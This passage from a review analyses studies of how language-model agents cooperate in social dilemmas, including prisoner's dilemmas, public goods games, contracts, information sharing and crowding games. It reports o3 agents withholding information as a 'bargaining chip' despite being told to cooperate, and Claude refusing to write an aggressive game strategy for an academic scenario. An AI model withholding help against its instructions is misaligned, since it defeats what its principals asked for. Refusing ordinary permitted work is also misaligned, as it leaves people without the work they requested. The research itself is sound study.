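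Cooperation can also break down without explicit reasoning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that in one social dilemma, with reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when shown one past round and 25 per cent when shown 80. When it was shown 40, the results varied widely from run to run. Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time in the same game, regardless of how many past rounds it was shown.

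Reasoning models do cooperate when it is clearly in their own interest. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played a harmony game, where cooperating is also the best selfish choice. All three cooperated every time, unlike the older models without reasoning. Reasoning also helped Rehm's groups survive when fish were scarce. In a public goods game, models apply the same skill to a choice where self-interest, at least in a single round, conflicts with the group's interest.

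## Prisoner's dilemmas: successive model generations, and the effect of contracts

Researchers have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to compare models with their successors. They have also tested whether new rules, such as enforceable contracts, get models to cooperate when they otherwise would not.

### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe whole strategies in words, rather than choose a move in every round. Each request specified an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. GPT-4o then turned each description into a Python program.

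Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude under each of three prompts. The default prompt explained the game and asked for a strategy. The "refine" prompt also made the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The "prose" prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation, and the model then adapted its plan for that situation to the game.

The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs, under which mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round. To find out which attitudes would spread if users copied whatever did well, Willis and colleagues simulated a population of 12 agents:

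1. Every agent plays a match against every other, using a randomly drawn strategy with its attitude.
2. The simulation picks one agent to copy. Agents with higher total scores are more likely to be picked.
3. The copy replaces an agent chosen at random.
4. The steps repeat until all 12 agents have the same attitude.

Biologists call this a Moran process. If attitude had no effect on scores, each attitude's chance of taking over the population would be about equal to its starting share.

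When runs started with four agents of each attitude, aggressive agents took over in 14 per cent of them with GPT-4o's default strategies and 4 per cent with Claude's. When runs started with eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other attitudes, aggressive agents took over in 66 per cent with GPT-4o's strategies and 36 per cent with Claude's.

The scores explain GPT-4o's results. Its cooperative strategies earned 3.00 points a round against each other and 1.55 against aggressive ones. Its aggressive strategies earned 2.09 against cooperative ones and 1.81 against each other. With four agents of each attitude, a cooperative agent therefore averages 2.47 points a round and an aggressive one 2.08. With eight aggressive agents, both average 1.94, so neither has an advantage and aggressive agents take over about 67 per cent of the time, in line with their starting share.

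Because the prompt sets the attitude, these results mainly measure how well a model writes aggressive strategies compared with cooperative ones. The evidence of what the models prefer is only indirect. Both models wrote neutral strategies that played almost exactly like their cooperative ones. Claude also often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics who could hide findings from a colleague, so Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

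### The successors

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with four newer models, including successors to the original two. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over.

| Starting population | Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of each attitude | Default | 4% | 2% | 14% | 2% |
| | Prose | 14% | 5% | 13% | 12% |
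| | Refine | 16% | 23% | 19% | 4% |
| Eight aggressive | Default | 36% | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| | Prose | 41% | 32% | 35% | 46% |
| | Refine | 50% | 59% | 49% | 28% |

Averaged over the three prompts, aggressive takeovers became less common in both families. Between OpenAI's two models, they fell from 15 to 6 per cent in the balanced population and from 50 to 32 per cent when most agents started out aggressive. Between Anthropic's two models, the corresponding falls were from 11 to 10 per cent and from 42 to 34 per cent.

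These gains disappeared when each move had a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite. With these errors, the average in the balanced population went from 22 per cent for GPT-4o to 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 23 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 27 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors help aggressive agents because a deliberate defection can look like an accident.

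GPT-5.4 Mini followed the instruction to be aggressive more fully than GPT-4o did. Its aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative opponents in about 2 per cent of rounds, compared with 26 per cent for GPT-4o's. The opponents retaliated, and the two sides then defected against each other for most of the match, so GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned only 1.08 points a round in these matches, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4o's. They spread less because of these low scores, so OpenAI's improvement under the default prompt does not mean that the newer model is more inclined to cooperate.

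Claude changed in the opposite direction under the refine prompt. The newer model's aggressive strategies earned 2.43 to 2.82 points a round, depending on the opponent's attitude, compared with 1.87 to 2.18 for the older model's. They took over the population more often, but their takeovers were also less harmful. A population of Claude Sonnet 4.6's refined aggressive agents earns 2.43 points a round, not far below the 3 for full cooperation, whereas a population of GPT-5.4 Mini's default aggressive agents earns 1.02.

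Zúñiga Bolívar ran each simulation 500 times, but every run drew on the same 25 strategies per attitude, so the runs don't measure how much the results would change if the model wrote a new set. The comparison between generations has two other weaknesses. GPT-5.4 Mini belongs to a smaller class of model than GPT-4o. Also, GPT-4o wrote the code for all the original strategies, while each developer's own model wrote the code for the new ones.

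Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the outcome depends more on the developer than on the model generation. When most agents started out aggressive and no moves were altered, the aggressive agents took over in an average of 48 per cent of runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 53 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average was 34 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32 per cent with GPT-5.4 Mini.

### Groups of up to 256 agents

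Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used the same approach for much larger groups. They asked six models for "collective" and "exploitative" strategies, 512 of each per game, and let these play in groups of 4 to 256. All three games lasted 20 rounds, and the strategies could take this into account:

- In a public goods game, the program doubles the contributions.
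- In a collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In a common resource game, a single round in which everyone takes the larger amount destroys the resource.

They conclude that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The clearest support comes from the common resource game. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini scored close to the minimum unless most agents had collective strategies. Two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, did better in groups without that majority.

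The older models may have done better only because they did not follow the instruction. Mistral 7B's collective and exploitative strategies were almost indistinguishable. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed both instructions closely. Its exploitative groups earned the lowest possible score in the public goods game, while its collective groups were the only ones to earn the maximum from the common resource at every group size. If newer models generally follow such instructions better, group outcomes will depend more on what users ask for.

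Other results count against a simple trend. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, earned a good score in the public goods game even when every agent had an exploitative strategy. GPT-5 Mini's collective and exploitative strategies were about as similar to each other as Llama's were. In the collective risk game, GPT-5 Mini did very badly in groups of 16 or more, partly because some of its strategies had players take turns contributing, for example with players in even positions contributing in even rounds. The prompt had ruled out such schedules because the players could not agree on one. These strategies then punished others for missing their turn.

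The study also includes only one model from each of six developers, so it cannot separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of its developer. A later version of the paper tests newer Google and OpenAI models. Among what it calls "selfish" strategies, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were the most likely to cooperate in the first round, and its selfish groups held up best.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who choose a model and an attitude and tend to copy those who earn more. They ran 100 simulations of each game for groups of 4 and 64. In the public goods game, Claude's exploitative strategies were the most common at the end of every simulation. In the common resource game, collective strategies always won in groups of 4, and the population reached 73 per cent of the possible gain. In groups of 64, exploitative strategies always won and the population reached 5 per cent.

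Aggressive strategies usually lost in the two-player simulations, and group size probably explains much of the difference from the group simulations. Retaliation in a pair hurts only the defector, but a player who stops contributing in a group hurts everyone. A player's own return on a contribution also shrinks as the group grows, from 0.5 points per point contributed in a group of four to about 0.03 in a group of 64.

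### The last round

de Melo and colleagues had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections. An extortionate partner cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating while earning more than it did. After each round, the model also saw a picture of the partner's face.

Claude's average cooperation rate barely changed, from 56.8 per cent for Claude 3.5 to 56.7 per cent for Claude 4.6. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 42.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 54.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. The newer models, which can all reason at length, distinguished sharply between partners, cooperating in 91 per cent of rounds with generous ones and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. The older models cooperated with generous partners in 74 per cent of rounds.

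The partner's facial expressions affected the newer models less. The older models cooperated in 54.6 per cent of rounds when the expressions suggested cooperative intentions and 43.6 per cent when they suggested competitive ones. Among the newer models, only Gemini 3 showed a significant overall effect. De Melo and colleagues suggest that these models fall back on expressions when other signals are missing or contradictory.

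The last round is a better test of a model's disposition than the average, because the partner can no longer reward or punish it. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 7 points and cooperating earns 5. Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had similar averages, but with generous partners Claude always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. Claude may have been generous, or it may have kept returning cooperation out of habit, without accounting for the end of the game.

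### Four ways to make cooperation pay

As noted earlier, the newer models in *CoopEval* (April 2026) almost always defected in single-round games. The researchers, who told every agent to maximise its own points, also compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. They see what happened in the last three rounds.
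- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round and see a record of what their new partner did before.
- **Mediation:** A player can let a mediator choose its move. Everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance.
- **Contracts:** Players can sign an agreement to pay one another amounts that depend on their moves.

In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 points and mutual defection pays 1. If only one player defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that player 2 points. A player's score then changes as follows:

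| Player's move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

Defecting earns a point more than cooperating without the contract, whatever the other player does, but a point less with it. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperating the better choice. A selfish player also benefits from signing, since both players expect 1 point without the contract and 2 with it. If both cooperate, nobody pays anything, but the players must know that the payment is enforceable.

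A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both use it, but defects for a player who uses it alone. If the other player uses the mediator, joining earns 2 points and staying out earns at most 1. If the other player stays out, the mediator defects, which is what a selfish player would do anyway. Using the mediator is therefore never worse than playing alone.

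When the game is repeated, direct reciprocity can make cooperation the better choice. If a partner responds to one defection by defecting for good, this requires at least a 50 per cent chance of another round, and the chance here is 80 per cent.

### How well the mechanisms worked

The researchers tested six models in four games, with every possible combination of models as players. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named the lower price gets 2 dollars extra and the other loses 2 dollars. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, until both charge 2 dollars. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money, and the other decides whether to share the returns.

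The table shows how much of the possible gain the players achieved on average. They score 0 per cent if everyone defects and 100 if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, longer record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
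| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In theory, selfish players could sustain full cooperation under any of the four mechanisms, as long as reputation includes the longer record. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under all of them, so agents still have to coordinate on the better outcome. Contracts make this easier because signing carries little risk, since a contract takes effect only if every player signs. Once everyone has signed a good contract, each player does best by cooperating and no longer has to guess what the others will do. With repetition, by contrast, an agent that cooperates first can lose points to one that does not.

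Voting also made it easier for the agents to get a good contract or mediator. Each agent proposed one, and the group voted on all the proposals, so one competent designer could be enough. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Mediators did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Alibaba's small Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator the group had chosen.

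The agents mostly gave selfish reasons for their choices. Under these mechanisms, they most often said they were maximising their own points or playing an equilibrium strategy. The results therefore show how well the models recognise that cooperation benefits them, but give little evidence of whether they would cooperate if it did not.

### When partners change

Repetition and reputation both depend on agents rewarding past cooperation, but changing partners reduced the average gain from 59 per cent to 32 per cent at best. The agents seem to have made poor use of the records. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. If the partner had defected, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. A few early defections could therefore spread through the group.

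Such defections were common in two of the games. In the first round with changing partners, the models other than Gemini 3 Flash free-rode or undercut the other seller at least half the time. In the reputation condition, the agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 per cent of their justifications and almost never mentioned returning help.

In the prisoner's dilemma with reputation, agents cooperated more when the researchers made future rounds less likely. A selfish agent should cooperate less in that case, because it has less to gain from a good reputation. Agents also cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds, perhaps because long histories are hard for the models to use.

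More capable models had no clear advantage under reputation. Qwen3-30B earned the most on average with either kind of record, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the least. GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5.2 with the shorter record and slightly worse with the longer one.

### What selection does

The researchers also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned more. All six models started with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps the higher-scoring models gained share from the others. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 7 to 2 per cent of the possible gain, because models that sometimes cooperated lost share to those that exploited them. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99 per cent.

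In Willis and colleagues' 2026 simulations, similar pressure usually favoured exploitation. Those games had no contracts or mediators, the strategies could anticipate the last round, and half the initial users had asked for exploitative strategies. Users who copy successful strategies can thus increase or reduce cooperation, depending on which strategies score best under the rules.

*CoopEval*'s simulation changes only how common each model is, so it cannot show what would happen if developers trained models under the same pressure. Those models might learn to write contracts that exploit careless partners.

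### Generosity and the use of institutions

The results for individual models separate unconditional generosity, or how much an agent gives up with no prospect of a return, from how well it uses institutions that reward cooperation. A single cooperation rate combines the two. The table shows each model's average earnings on the same scale as before. A model can score below 0 if others exploit it, and above 100 if it receives payments under a contract.

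| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −13% | 50% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 59% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 62% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13% | 65% | 85% | 114% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9% | 63% | 87% | 106% |
| Qwen3-30B | 9% | 54% | 58% | 78% |

GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the single-round games other than the public goods game. It was the only model that often cooperated without a mechanism, and it earned the least with mediators and contracts. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost never cooperated without a mechanism but did far better than GPT-4o with one.

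However, GPT-4o may not have been generous. In some cases it recognised which move was best for itself but chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". It did this in games without a mechanism, where it would look generous, and when deciding whether to use a mediator, where it would look incompetent. GPT-5.2 may have been better at carrying out the instruction to maximise its own points, which would explain both changes even if it was no less generous than GPT-4o.

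Extra reasoning made little difference to how strongly Gemini 3 Flash responded to its partner's play or how readily it gave up points in the last round. It was the only model that the researchers tested with reasoning both on and off. A newer model also doesn't have to lose one of these tendencies as it gains the other. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, Claude 4.6 responded strongly to how its partner played and still gave up points in the last round.

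Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score with contracts comes largely from the public goods game. It earned an average of 0.85 points there, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B earned 1.78. The results varied widely between repeats. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Its earnings recovered in the simulation as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which occasionally defected, became rarer.

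## Free help and crowded resources: failures that greed does not explain

Contracts worked in *CoopEval* because they made cooperation serve each agent's own interest. But groups of agents can also do badly when no agent gains by failing to cooperate. In one experiment, agents failed to pass on information even though they would have lost nothing by sharing it. In others, they crowded onto one of two roads or servers when a selfish agent would have switched to the other.

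### Sharing that costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues put ten copies of a model in an imaginary company and told each one to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own ten. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces drawn at random from the 100. A completed task earns $10,000, and a new one replaces it.

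A run lasts 20 rounds, in which the agents act one at a time in random order. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, any number of times. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends, so it loses nothing by helping, but it gains nothing either, because only the agent that submits a task earns the revenue. A purely selfish agent would therefore have no reason to grant or refuse a request, while an agent that followed its instructions would grant them all.

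With perfect play, each agent asks for everything it lacks, receives it before its next turn and then submits both tasks. Ten agents playing this way complete 20 tasks every two rounds, or about 200 in a run. A simple program that played this way completed 204, and the scores below are percentages of that figure.

To find out why groups fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the communication at a time:

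1. **The program makes the requests.** Every round, it asks the holders for each piece that an agent lacks. The agents only have to send pieces and submit tasks, so a low score suggests that they are not sending what others need.
2. **The program answers the requests.** It immediately sends whatever an agent asks for. The agents only have to ask and submit, so a low score means that they are doing one of these badly.

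| Model | No automation | Program requests | Program answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-5-mini could do the work but shared too little, while Gemini-2.5-Flash had the opposite problem. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini resembled GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini fell short both at doing the work and at sharing. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 shared readily and lost a little performance through incomplete requests.

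Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, noting that o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini. The correlation between output and a general capability score was only 0.16 across the eight models, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The gap between o3 and o3-mini almost disappears when the program takes over either side, so it is poor evidence that o3 is less willing to share. Google's larger model beat its smaller one in all three columns.

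### Unwilling or mistaken?

The agents wrote down private thoughts every turn, and Yadav and colleagues searched these for phrases about withholding or bargaining. Such phrases appeared in 39 per cent of o3's thoughts, 8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The researchers conclude that the models that shared too little did so deliberately.

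That fits o3 much better than o3-mini, which used such phrases in only 0.1 per cent of its thoughts. o3-mini and GPT-5-mini also completed fewer than half as many tasks when the program made their requests as when they made their own. Unwillingness to share does not explain why extra requests would make things worse. The agents may have lost track of the requests, since each agent would get about seven a round at first, and more later as copies spread and the program asked every holder.

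Some of o3's shortfall had nothing to do with sharing. When the program made the requests, o3 submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the information, although each submission would have earned it money. Submitting them all would have raised its output from 31 tasks to about 73, still only 36 per cent of the best possible result.

The agents may also have thought that sending a piece meant losing it, because the prompt tells them to "transfer" information and never says that the sender keeps a copy. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything, "so I can retain what I need". It could have discovered its mistake, because pieces that an agent has sent stay on its own list. Even believing this, an agent would have reason to withhold very little. At the start, it holds on average fewer than one of the eight pieces that its two tasks need, so it could give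 away the other nine or so pieces it holds without delaying its current work.

Another possible cause is a board in the prompt that shows how much each agent has earned, which may make the task look like a contest. When Yadav and colleagues hid the board, along with public system messages and the agent's earlier thoughts, output rose by 49 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 22 per cent for o3, but fell by 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

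They also tested two remedies. The first was an explicit protocol, which told agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others asked for and submit tasks as soon as they could. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. These are the average numbers of tasks completed:

| Model | Original prompt | Protocol | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 |
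| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 |

According to Yadav and colleagues, protocols help models that lack competence, and payments help those that lack willingness. The results for o3 fit this, but GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol than from payments, even though its main problem was failing to share. It may not have realised that the general instruction to cooperate meant answering every request. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained little from either, although it was the clearest case of poor organisation.

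The case for an uncooperative disposition is therefore strongest for o3, which bargained openly and responded better to money than to instructions. But the payment is an imperfect test, because it appears to add to the company's revenue as well as the sender's, so an agent that cared only about the group would also respond to it. A more direct test would be to tell the agents that they keep a copy of whatever they send. Neither remedy included this.

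### The crowded bar

Agents that share everything they know can still fail if they all act on it in the same way. The standard example is the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem, which *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) summarises. Each week, people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full. They cannot talk to each other and know only past attendance.

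Suppose four agents want to visit a bar with room for two, and only one of them went last week. Each reasons that there will be space, so all four go. The following week, each remembers the crowd and stays home, so the bar is empty. Then all four return. Every agent follows a sensible rule, yet the bar is always overcrowded or empty.

They would do better by flipping coins. Three or four agents would then turn up in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, so the bar would be overcrowded 31 per cent of the time instead of every other week. Average attendance is two in both cases, but its variance differs. If N agents each go with probability p, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance is

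Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

This gives 1 for four agents that flip separate coins and 4 for four agents that always do the same thing. But in the shared fishery, the group does well when every agent makes the same moderate catch, so it can help if the agents are copies of one model.

### Larger models under scarcity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four commercial models played this game. An agent scored a point for going when the bar had room or staying at home when it was overcrowded, and otherwise lost a point. With four agents and room for two, the smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overcrowded the bar in 53.8 per cent of rounds, and the larger ones (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5 per cent.

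The paper attributes the overcrowding to more capable models finding the same patterns in the attendance record and so acting together. This can explain only part of it, because the larger models must also have gone too often. An overcrowded round needs at least three visitors, so if average attendance were two, at most two-thirds of rounds could be overcrowded.

The scoring encourages this, because staying at home is rewarded only when the bar is overcrowded. At equilibrium, four selfish agents choosing independently with the same probability would each go about 65 per cent of the time, overcrowding the bar in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as selfish players would, and only the larger models did clearly worse. Coin flips are a fair benchmark for someone who wants to prevent overcrowding, but the prompt told agents to maximise their own score.

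The size comparison is also weak. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs varied in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. In groups of three with room for one, cautious agents overcrowded the bar in 25 per cent of rounds and optimistic ones in 89 per cent. The 72.5 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's analysis of individual agents. For that figure to be right, the four agents would have to be in an overcrowded bar at least 54 per cent of the time on average. Yet the paper places 19 of the 20 agents from its large-model groups of four in a category that averaged 21 per cent.

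### The ratio of capacity to population

According to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), making agents more sophisticated harms the group when the shared resource has room for less than about half of them, and helps when it has room for more. By this rule, seven electric cars that share two charging stations should run identical, simple software, while seven cars that share five stations should run varied models that learn.

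The experiments behind this rule used seven agents running on very small, old models (124 to 410 million parameters), including GPT-2. Each model received a string of recent attendance figures and predicted the next one. A separate program turned the prediction into a probability of going. "Sophistication" referred to mixing different models, letting agents adjust how far they followed their model's prediction, and letting them form groups with similar agents, not to using a more capable model.

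Johnson explains the condition by the size of the groups the agents form. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. A group of three that acts together overloads a resource with room for two but fits into one with room for four.

A simpler explanation is that the sophisticated agents did not match their demand to the capacity, which they were never told. Johnson's simplest population is a calculation in which each agent goes with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. Compare it with seven agents that flip fair coins whatever the capacity:

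| Room for | Overload with fair coins | Overload with probabilities matched to capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 94% | 26% |
| 2 of 7 | 77% | 32% |
| 5 of 7 | 6% | 36% |

Fair coins also do worse than the simplest population under scarcity and better under abundance, and the order reverses at exactly one half. With room for one, the most sophisticated agents overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, close to the result for fair coins. With plenty of room, their average demand stayed at three or four, so they avoided overload partly by leaving capacity unused. Johnson's condition is therefore weak evidence on whether more capable language models would do worse under scarcity. The direct evidence is Mori and Johnson's uncontrolled comparison.

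### Same information, same choice

Two later studies give better evidence that similar agents make correlated choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 Mini each chose between two roads every day. A trip took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all took the same road. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the message also included a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, about 96 per cent of the agents used the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

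The agents avoided one road because they expected it to be crowded, but it never was. When 47 of them were on the other road and only three on this one, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. Greedier agents that learned from their travel times would have eased the jam. But the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of the extended runs.

Groups of 20 people who received the same warning averaged 62 minutes per trip. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, which may have helped keep the roads balanced. In groups of the same size, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people. Giving agents different information also helped. When all 20 agents saw only the previous day's travel times, trips averaged 71 minutes. The average was 95 minutes when all of them received the tip and warning,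 and 65 minutes when five received the tip and warning and the rest saw the travel times.

More reasoning did not reliably solve the problem. It cut GPT-5.4 Mini's average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to 70–75, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more when warned, but they never settled on one road, and their trips became only three to five minutes longer.

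The same team found a similar effect when agents received good news. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each have one job left and one chance to complete it. One server can take six jobs and the other two. A shared record tells every agent that the larger server, which had failed, is working again. If all nine choose it, six jobs succeed and the smaller server is unused. Each agent then has a two-in-three chance of success, but any one of them would have been certain to succeed if it alone had chosen the smaller server.

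Nearly all agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the larger server, so these groups completed about six of the eight possible jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's agents favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. If every agent had chosen the larger server with probability of about 0.74, a group would have averaged 7.4 jobs. The more capable models were no better than Haiku at dividing the work. Crowding did no harm when the agents had another round to finish, or when only six jobs remained.

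These failures can happen without the agents copying one another. The nine agents received identical prompts and could not see each other's choices, so each had the same probability of making a given choice. To test whether different inputs would help, Ezaki and colleagues added a number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol's groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs without a number, 7.25 when each agent got a different number, and 5.12 when all nine got the same one. The agents chose the larger server almost equally often whether their numbers were different or the same, so the difference in jobs completed came from which choices occurred together in each group.

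Sol's agents seem to have compared their number with a cut-off. In a separate test with numbers between 0 and 1, they never chose the smaller server when their number was below 0.7, but usually did when it was higher. Giving agents different numbers also raised Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's average from 5.04 jobs to 7.25, while Haiku and Luna almost always chose the larger server whatever their number. Sol used a medium amount of reasoning and Flash-Lite very little, so agents did not need extended reasoning to benefit from different inputs.

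## Whether capability causes the differences

In the crowding experiments, outcomes depended mainly on how alike the agents were, and extra capability helped little. Capability is hard to isolate in the other games too, because most studies compared models that also differ in developer, age or training, and each study used its own game and prompt.

### The comparisons side by side

In the table, "up" means that the more capable models, or those that reasoned more, cooperated more or kept their group going longer.

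| Game | Study | Models | Comparison | Direction | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery, pasture and river | Piatti and colleagues | Claude 3, Qwen, Llama, Mistral | Size | Up in Claude 3 and Qwen, flat in the others | 5 per scenario |
| Fishery with starvation, no laws | Rehm | Four same-developer pairs | Size | Up in two pairs, flat in one, down in one | 5 per model |
| Fishery with starvation, harshest level | Rehm | Eight models | Reasoning off and on | Up | 5 per model |
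| Donor game | Vallinder and Hughes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o | Developer | No clear order | 5 per model |
| Donation game with gossip | Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasoning off and on | Almost flat | 5 per setting |
| Repeated public goods game | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Four ordinary and three reasoning models | Reasoning and developer | Down | 5, but 1 for the costliest |
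| Repeated public goods game | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | o3-mini | Reasoning effort | Up | 5, 5 and 1 |
| Single-round public goods game | Li and Shirado | Four same-developer pairs | Reasoning | Down | 100 per model |
| Prisoner's dilemma, written strategies | Zúñiga Bolívar | Two OpenAI and two Anthropic models | Generation | Up, but not when moves contained errors | 500 simulations with one set of strategies |
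| Orchard and river with hidden rules | Guo and colleagues | Eight models | Developer and generation | Best model first, no clear order below it | 3 maps per game |

Whether more capability or reasoning improves cooperation depends on the game. It usually helped agents keep a fishery alive, but usually reduced how much they contributed to a common pool.

GPT-4o had the best survival rate in the 2024 fishery experiments but came last of three models in the donor game. In the repeated public goods game, it contributed more than any reasoning model. Its capability was about the same in all three studies, so capability alone cannot explain why it came first in one and last in another.

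A model's rank also depends on which other models are tested. Vallinder and Hughes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is newer than the Claude models in the fishery, so GPT-4o could have ranked below it without being any less cooperative than it was there. But GPT-4o also ranked below Gemini 1.5 Flash, a far cheaper model.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o came last in the donor game, while the company's later GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models in his prisoner's dilemma. He suggests that a model's cooperativeness depends on its generation as well as its developer. But the two models played different games, so we can't tell whether the model or the game made the difference.

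### Post-training with the base model held fixed

The most obvious difference between developers is how they post-train their models, so post-training is the natural explanation for cases such as Affonso's, where OpenAI's and Google's small models both became more capable but their cooperation rates moved in opposite directions. To test this explanation, researchers need models that differ only in post-training.

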